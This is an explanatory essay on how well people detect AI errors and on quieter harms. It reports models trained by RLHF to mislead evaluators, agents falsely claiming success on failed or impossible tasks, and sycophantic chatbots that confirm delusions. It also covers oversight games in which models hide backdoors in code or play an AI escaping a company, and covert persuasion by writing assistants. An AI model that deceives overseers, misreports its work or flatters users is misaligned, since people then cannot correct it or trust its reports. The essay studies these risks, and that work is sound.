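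The students judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). They caught 64 of the 120 errors if they were right about all 23 sound claims, and 87 if they were wrong about all 23. They therefore missed between 33 and 56 errors, in their own fields and on reports they had chosen themselves. Rejecting every hidden claim without reading it would have scored 84%, though the students could not have known that. They had also reported high confidence in their answers. Their accuracy later rose to 90.9% when they reviewed evidence from AI checkers.

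*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people can tell when an AI system's judgment is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

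The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they disagreed with the altered score. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that the researchers considered correct. They caught larger errors more often, but the rate rose only from 29% when the score was off by two points to 41% at three and 55% at four, the full width of the scale.

Seeing an error seldom changed what the raters did. They revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. They often had no need to revise, because they had scored the video before seeing the AI's score and could keep their own. A shopkeeper who asks an AI system to build his website has no earlier judgment to rely on.

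Dong and colleagues also found an error that nobody had planted. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. A biology teacher would probably have noticed it too, so the raters' agreement reflected a gap in knowledge that they shared.

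*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and AI models had the most trouble spotting errors in reasoning that left out a necessary step. Contradictions and invented facts appear in the text, but readers can notice an omission only if they know what should have been there. A report that fails to mention a side effect may therefore be more dangerous than one that gets the side effect's frequency wrong.

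These numbers don't show whether people are getting worse at catching errors over time, because the tasks, reviewers and errors all differ between studies. People have long missed many errors in each other's work. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into scientific manuscripts and sent them to peer reviewers. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the inserted problems, and training helped little.

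### What planted errors cannot show

Researchers have to understand an error to plant it and score the answers. Huang and colleagues checked every alteration by hand. Dong and colleagues started with 34 altered scores and dropped eight, to keep only errors that a viewer could verify from the video and on which expert opinion was clear. These sensible precautions restrict such studies to errors that a competent person could find. The studies can therefore measure how often people miss errors they could have seen, but not how many errors nobody could see.

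Errors were also frequent in Huang and colleagues' test set, where about two in five claims were wrong, counting both the planted errors and those the AI systems had made themselves. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes have good reason to keep looking, so laboratory catch rates may overstate the share of errors people would catch in a system that seldom fails. In the invented example, Version 3 makes one error in every 20,000 tasks, and few people would check the 19,000th task as carefully as the first.

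They could also be too pessimistic. In a careless report, one bad reference often leads the reader to check the others. When a researcher alters a single sentence in an otherwise sound report, the reader gets no such warning.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. Researchers could ask novices to judge work that specialists can judge reliably, with the novices standing in for future specialists who face work beyond their understanding. Or they could ask an AI system to redo research that people finished after the system's training data ends, so that the answer exists but the system has not seen it. Both designs still need someone who knows the truth, but they let researchers vary the gap between the worker and the judge and measure how the share of errors caught changes.

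### When training rewards approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how training affects people's ability to detect AI errors. The experiment compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another wrote short programs. Each had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers have long since replaced these small models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

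For the reading questions, the researchers tried two training signals. One imitated human judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

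| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

These rises are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted between 50% and 62% more wrong answers than before. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the number of missed errors on those questions grew by the same proportion as the share. Overall, people approved of the models' work more often, although the models had barely become more accurate.

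The wrong answers had changed in ways that made the evaluators' usual checks less effective. The reading model invented more convincing statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code, so the students had to rely on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds, up from 540), so reduced effort does not explain the errors they missed.

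In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that errors had become harder to see because of flaws in the proxies, which were the imitated human judgments and the two simple tests, rather than because of training itself. Greater ability was not the cause either, since these models had gained very little of it. The experiment shows that developers can make errors harder to see without making a system any better, but it does not settle whether this happens whenever a system improves.

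Three minutes is also very little time to check an argument about a passage of several thousand words. Many people take less time than that over a chatbot's answer, but an engineer takes far longer over a bridge design before signing off on it.

### Stronger systems and weaker overseers

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well such supervision works as the gap in ability widens. They used AI models for both roles, with one model trying to misbehave and another, usually weaker, trying to stop it.

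The researchers scored the models with chess-style Elo ratings. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. In each game, every model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

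The first of the four games was Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious flaw in a working program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company while a second model guards it.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability. They assumed the best available chain of supervision, in which a trusted model may vet a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. The estimated rates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The rates fell further as the supervised systems grew stronger.

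Those estimates support the worry, but other results in the same study complicate it. In Mafia, models' skill at detection improved faster than their skill at deception as their general ability rose. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly better at beating an overseer. Human reviewers do not improve with each release, so they would do worse against stronger models in a game like Mafia, where stronger models deceive better, but only slightly worse in the other two.

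Backdoor Code provides the most direct evidence on technical errors. Stronger models won more often as attackers, but only because more of their hidden flaws worked. The inspector was no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. So the number of missed flaws rose while the share of working flaws that were missed stayed roughly level, which is the opposite of the change from Version 1 to Version 3 in the invented example.

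These results don't measure how well people detect errors. The models were playing assigned roles, and the flaws were deliberate rather than honest mistakes. Engels and colleagues also note that many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The experiment does show that the share of flaws missed need not rise as systems become more capable, even when a system is deliberately hiding them.

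An earlier paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), used ordinary questions to compare several families of models as developers made them larger and trained them on feedback. The models did better on questions that people find easy. But even with the larger and more heavily trained models, there was no range of easy questions where a user could safely leave the answers unchecked, so a busy reviewer could not safely check only the hard ones.

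A direct test of the premise would give reviewers of constant skill the natural errors of several generations of AI systems, without telling them which system made which, and then wait until the truth was known. The experiments by Wen, Engels and their colleagues each cover part of this test. Until someone runs all of it, the strongest support for a rising share of missed errors is the argument that developers remove visible errors first. That argument is persuasive for any product whose makers respond to complaints, but it doesn't show whether the number of missed errors is rising.

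### Work that is easier to check than to do

People can miss a larger share of errors but fewer errors overall if the total falls by a larger factor than the share rises. This happens between Versions 2 and 3 of the invented example. People can often check work they could not do themselves, which helps keep that share down. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to a third, even if a computer took a year to find the two factors. A traveller who could not have planned a route still knows whether it got her to the station. In mathematics, computer programs can check every step of a formal proof.

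Easy checks also help developers, who can train a system on the result of the check instead of on a person's opinion. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with such checks "crisp" because they have clear standards of success and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear standards, and people misjudge some of them in systematic ways, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a different situation, which makes those tasks hard to supervise. If developers improve crisp work fastest, the remaining errors will increasingly be in fuzzy work. The share of errors that people miss would then rise because systems make fewer errors in crisp work. That is fairly reassuring, but only for people who mostly use AI for crisp tasks.

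Research contains both kinds of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' results and firmly rejected both.

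So experts can still catch errors by some very capable systems. But these judges had an unusual advantage, because they had worked on the same questions themselves. A manager who reads only the agent's final report lacks that advantage, and final reports are unreliable. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of AI agents on complete scientific workflows in which one system reported that the work was complete in three quarters of the failed runs that could be examined. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. A user can catch that kind of error by running the program, but may have no similar test for a report on what an experiment means.

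Checking also takes time, even when it is easy. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. That is reasonable for work that matters, but it also gives busy people a reason to check less as they come to trust the system.

### From missed errors to damage

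If people catch large errors more easily than small ones, the errors they miss should be less serious on average. The teaching-video study offers some support for this, but the effect is small. If the planted errors had been split equally between gaps of two, three and four points, the average error would have been three points, and the average missed error would have been 2.85 points at the catch rates Dong and colleagues found. Size on a rating scale is also a poor guide to harm, since one wrong digit in a drug dose can kill a patient.

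Once people catch an error, it does little further damage, but an error they miss stays in use and does more damage as people build on it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system invents a flawed way of measuring safety, and other systems inherit the flaw as they improve their scores on it. A reviewer could check every later result carefully and still miss the problem, because each result would be correct by the accepted measure.

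Science normally recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. The delay did little harm, since nothing irreversible depended on the ether. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases where an error could cause irreversible harm before anyone finds it. For example, a flawed study might persuade a company that a dangerous AI system is safe, and the company may release the system before anyone discovers the flaw. Missed errors therefore do the most damage where people act quickly on AI work and cannot undo the action, so a low error rate is less reassuring there than in a physics journal.

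A single missed error can also appear in many places at once. Suppose a company has ten AI-written studies that all find its new system safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training, so they are more likely to make the same mistake. A reviewer who does not question the assumption in the first study will probably not question it in the other nine, and will feel more certain after reading each one.

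## How can people be harmed by a system they are satisfied with?

A shopkeeper whose AI-built website leaks his customers' addresses may be satisfied with it because he lacks the skill to see the flaw. He still knows what he wants from a website, and he would be furious if he found out about the leak. An AI system can also alter a person's judgment, so that they have no complaint even after seeing everything the system did.

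Suppose a man quarrels with his brother over an unpaid loan and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could harm him in any of three ways, and he might still thank it. It could persuade him, falsely, that his brother is lying about having lost his job. It could convince him that an unpaid debt ends a relationship, although he has always put family before money. Or it could write a cold letter, which he sends unchanged even though he wanted to make peace.

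*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses these three routes to define situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. The paper uses "values" to mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS instead is not disempowered in this sense.

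The man's chances of discovering the harm depend on how it happened. If he was left with a false belief, a letter from his brother's old employer would correct it. A borrowed value judgment is harder to correct, because he will use it to judge whatever he learns. If he only sent the wrong letter, his own judgment is intact, and he may regret sending it as soon as his brother stops answering the phone.

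### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. With two outside colleagues, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a stronger model graded the rest for each route as none, mild, moderate or severe. The stronger model's grade was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

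The researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment. For false beliefs, a severe case might be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. To compare ratings, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

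| Route | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Borrowed value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Scripted actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

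The percentages come from the December conversations, and the ratings come from the separate sample. This is why borrowed value judgments have a rating for actual harm even though the December analysis found no actual harm of that kind.

Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand for every route. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate and severe cases were much more common in personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

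The false beliefs usually came from users, and chatbots endorsed them, for instance by answering "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them. Some chatbots labelled users' partners "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. Others wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and seldom pushed back.

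Higher ratings for these conversations are a problem for a company that uses ratings to measure benefit to users. Companies often train a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts chosen to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. The preference model therefore neither pushed the chatbot towards such answers, as users' raw ratings might have, nor steered it away from them.

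People do notice some of the harm later. Users who had sent AI-written messages to partners and relatives came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They gave low ratings, which a company could learn from. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and rated those conversations above average, so the company may receive praise for the conversations that harmed them.

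The ratings have serious limits as evidence. They come from people who chose to give feedback, they apply to whole conversations, and they cannot show how the same person would have rated a more candid answer. The December analysis looked at single conversations with one company's chatbot, so it would miss a user who regretted a message a month later and never mentioned it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they have probably undercounted actual harm. Their count of potential harm could be too high or too low, because some partners really are abusive and a model cannot identify them from one side of a quarrel.

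### Opinions from a writing assistant

Experiments can show whether an AI system changed people's minds, because they include people who did not use it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for one side and did not tell the participants.

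People who wrote posts about social media with an assistant that favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone. Their answers to a later survey also shifted. In that survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, but the task took only about six minutes.

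Few participants noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on their writing. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced. When it disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called it balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of the people it agreed with, and a fifth of those it disagreed with, thought it had affected their argument.

The assistant in that experiment ran on GPT-3, which is now very old, but the result has held up with later models. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first of two experiments, an assistant that favoured standardised testing moved people almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale. It also moved the roughly 30% who accepted none of its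 text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the shift.

The 2023 experiment asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had written their posts. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance, and people still moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

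Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session and pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When a suggestion appeared, writers tended to stop developing their own ideas and ask themselves whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked. A few noticed the slant, including one who thought the suggestions had an agenda.

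Writers who check whether they agree with each sentence an assistant suggests can catch a false one, but they will not catch a one-sided selection of true ones this way, especially when the assistant keeps interrupting them as they try to think of other points.

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily harm them, since a good newspaper can change their minds for the better. None of these experiments tested whether the new opinions lasted, but they show that people can adopt a view from a machine, believe they reached it themselves and consider the machine fair. That leaves them with no apparent reason to contest its influence.

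### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on its effects. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum, where members had blamed the person who posted it. They then read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the other, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

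| Measure (seven-point scales) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In the version of their paper published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. People who talked to a flattering AI rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again than people who talked to a critical one. Many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", about as often as people described the critical one that way.

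The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In the experiment on people's own conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so they were comparing two slanted advisers. Participants' judgment clearly followed the chatbot's, but because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, nobody knows which participants had been in the right.

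*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and found smaller effects. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the difference in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people humbler.

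Ibrahim and colleagues did find a slower effect in a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. Their lower satisfaction coincided with feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. Such a user could easily conclude that their friends had become less sympathetic.

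People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, which is a very large difference. Some people also object to flattery without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9.5% of the online discussions it covers expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery, while about 10% welcomed it.

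People notice a chatbot's flattery more easily than its effect on their own thinking. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems with chatbots. One participant who did poorly with the flattering chatbot attributed this to asking uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked for any. Both blamed themselves, as Wendy Sanford had blamed herself for her depression.

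Companies also have reason to expect dissatisfied users if they remove the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because it seemed to understand them best. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a deliberately objective AI below the baseline version on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). A company that made its chatbot more candid might therefore receive more complaints and conclude that it had made the chatbot worse.

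### Advice that is good at every step

Subtle influence could also serve someone else's plan. Suppose a small manufacturer asks an AI assistant how to cut costs, and the assistant's owner also sells business software. The assistant suggests moving the accounts to that software, which saves $10,000 a year. Later it suggests moving the customer records too, which saves another $5,000, and then ending the contract with an IT consultant who now has little to do, which saves $20,000. The manufacturer now saves $35,000 a year and is delighted with the advice.

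By then, leaving the software would cost him $150,000, so its seller raises the price by $40,000 a year. He is now $5,000 a year worse off than when he started, and going back would take 30 years to pay for itself. He will notice the price rise, but he will probably blame the software company rather than the advice. A reviewer who examined any one of the three recommendations would find it sound. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to compare the whole series with advice the manufacturer never received.

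If a company trains an assistant to increase revenue, and customers who cannot leave bring in more, training may favour advice that makes leaving difficult, even if nobody planned it.

The evidence does not cover strategic advice spread over months. The experiments on writing assistants show that people who check a slanted selection item by item can miss the slant, but only in a single sitting and on a single question. Sharma and colleagues looked at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a longer strategy. The reasons to worry about strategic advice are the incentives and long experience with human advisers who earn commissions.

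### Power over what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British sociologist Steven Lukes argued that his colleagues had defined power too narrowly. Some looked only at who wins open disputes, such as a vote on a pollution law. Others also counted the power to keep a subject off the agenda, so that no vote takes place. Lukes proposed a third dimension, power over what people believe and want. People with this power can prevent grievances from forming, so an absence of complaints does not prove consent.

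One of Lukes's examples came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where one steel company dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to say anything, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the subject. Lukes thought it reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they could have clean air without losing their jobs.

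Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is much harder to say whether a man should forgive his brother. For such cases, Lukes needed evidence of what people would think if nobody were exercising power over them, and he suggested watching how they behave in unusual times, when control weakens. A randomised experiment gives similar evidence more neatly. The people who wrote without an assistant showed roughly what the others would have thought without one, which no participant could have worked out about themselves. But if almost everyone comes to use the same few assistants, researchers will struggle to find people they have not influenced.

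The philosopher Jon Elster described how grievances can disappear without anyone exercising power. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, through a process he neither chooses nor notices. Elster called this an adaptive preference, and distinguished it from deliberately learning to live with one's limits and from learning through experience that one prefers something else.

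Suppose a bank closes a branch and replaces its staff with a chatbot, and a year later a customer says she never much liked discussing money with people anyway. Her contentment may be adaptive, meaning she stopped wanting what she could no longer have, or she may have discovered that the chatbot is better. Elster's account suggests testing this by giving her back the option she lost. If the branch reopens and she returns at once, her contentment was probably adaptive, but if she knows both services well and stays with the chatbot, she probably finds it better. The bank cannot distinguish these cases from a satisfaction survey alone, and it has little reason to reopen a branch to find out.

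### Is it paternalism to worry about satisfied people?

If a woman likes her chatbot, knows that it flatters her and wants to keep it, other people seem to have no right to say it harms her. Powerful people have often dismissed opinions they disliked as the product of manipulation. The charge of manipulation is also hard for her to answer, because her accuser can treat her contentment as further proof.

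John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a passer-by may pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man already knows the risk, the decision is generally his. By this standard, correcting a false belief respects a person's choices. The man who believes his brother is lying presumably wants to know the truth, just as the man who sends a cold letter by mistake wants to make peace.

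The objection is strongest for borrowed value judgments. Facts about the bridge cannot settle whether debts matter more than brothers, and an expert who claims to know a stranger's authentic values may be describing his own. Sharma and colleagues share this concern. They argue that an AI system that replaced users' values with better ones would also disempower those users, and they do not regard deferring to others as a problem in itself.

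But changing a chatbot's default behavior does not override anyone, because someone has to choose the default. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings has already chosen one. If the company makes the default more candid, the woman who enjoys flattery can still ask for flattery, and she will then know she is being flattered.

Telling people about an influence may not free them from it, as the failed warnings about the writing assistants suggest. They may also need something to compare their views against that did not come from the system. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. The man with the brother could likewise note what he hopes for from the quarrel before he describes it to a chatbot. A separate AI system might one day warn him if he were drifting from that hope. If he rereads his note a month later and still thinks the debt matters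 more, he may have changed his mind, and nobody else is entitled to reverse that.

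## Why might a gradual loss of human influence give no one anything to contest?

The man who let a chatbot change his mind about his brother lost some influence over his own life. People can also lose influence over the institutions they live under, even if nobody deceives or flatters them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of sensible decisions to let AI do work that people used to do. Gradual disempowerment requires neither hostility nor a sudden leap in ability, whereas most stories of AI catastrophe involve a hostile system that seizes control suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues still think it could end in a permanent loss of control and perhaps in human extinction.

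### Why institutions have needed people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people imperfectly, but they could do far worse. One reason they don't is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies or changing jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. For example, a government that starves its workers soon has nobody to tax. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

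People supply most of the work in the economy and do most of the buying. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) and payments for labour at around 60%. People have money to spend mainly because others need their work.

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse to act against a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, to show what happens when a state needs its citizens less. Their governments can tax people lightly and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so ordinary citizens have less influence over them.

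Culture has depended on people too, since an idea could survive only if people held it and passed it on. A belief that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. This set a very loose limit on how harmful an idea could be.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Most pensioners in rich countries neither work nor fight, yet politicians are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Deliberate control can evidently last long after a state stops depending on people's work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet tried to run with almost no human labour.

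### What AI could change

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to compete with people at nearly every mental task, including the ones they would have moved on to. Companies that kept human staff would then be at a disadvantage, because a company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train a person, and the taxes and workplace rules that apply to employees mostly don't apply to software. Requiring human approval for every decision would also make a company slower to react than its rivals. Students who saw this coming might stop training for the threatened jobs, leaving employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

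At first people might grow richer while their choices mattered less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose a country's income doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while the workers' share falls from 60% to 40%. Workers' income rises by a third, from $60 billion to $80 billion, but all other income triples, from $40 billion to $120 billion, and businesses focus more on whoever controls that other income. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

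A state funded by taxes on AI companies would lose less when its citizens were poor or angry. It could use AI systems for policing and surveillance, which would not refuse orders out of sympathy with protesters. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. In culture, AI systems could offer more patience and affection than busy friends can, and produce most of the songs, news and arguments. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

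One institution may not correct the loss of human influence in another. Suppose automation puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can now eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of rescue moves the problem from the economy to the state. Institutions also influence one another whether or not this serves people's interests, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes.

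### A harm made of good decisions

Suppose a delivery company has 100 dispatchers. Ten retire each year, and the company gives their work to an AI system. Customers get their parcels sooner, and the remaining dispatchers get a pay rise. After nine years, ten dispatchers are left. A strike by all the dispatchers would have stopped every van in the first year, but now it would delay only one parcel in ten. The company then introduces night shifts that the ten dispatchers hate. They know what is wrong and who did it, but they can no longer force the company to change it.

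None of the earlier decisions gave the dispatchers much to contest. Those who left had chosen to retire, and those who stayed were better paid. Reversing one year's decision would have left 20 dispatchers instead of ten, and a strike would still have delayed only one parcel in five. A manager could also have truthfully said that rival companies were doing the same and would take the business of any company that refused. If the same thing happens in tax offices, newsrooms and armies, people lose influence over society as a whole, even though no single decision is to blame.

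Contestation is supposed to correct an AI system whose objective is wrong, but the dispatch software sends vans out efficiently, as its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. An engineer who tested each system separately, or a reviewer who examined each complaint, could therefore approve every system. The fault would lie in the incentives that connect the systems, which no single company sets.

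Kulveit and colleagues warn of harms that people cannot easily imagine "or even recognize in advance". But when they ask whether people would notice their loss of influence and stop it, most of their answer concerns power. People might see what is happening and still fail to stop it, because companies that grew rich by replacing people could spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still.

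Absolute disempowerment would be very hard to miss, because people notice when they cannot afford food. If the harm goes unnoticed, it will be in the comfortable period before that, when incomes are still rising and people have the most power to change course.

### Recordings that still look fine

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that trial and error works well for easily measured goals. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. If it wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, it has no quick result to learn from. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap until systems pursuing measurable proxies had more influence over society than people's own intentions.

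Complaints can themselves become such a proxy. If a city judges its police by how few complaints it receives, the police can do well by treating people better or by making complaints harder to file. Christiano listed suppressed complaints and a false sense of security among the likely results of setting police such targets. He thought people would overcome these problems for a while by improving the measures. Eventually, improving them would become too complex for human reasoning, and people would hand that job to more systems trained by trial and error.

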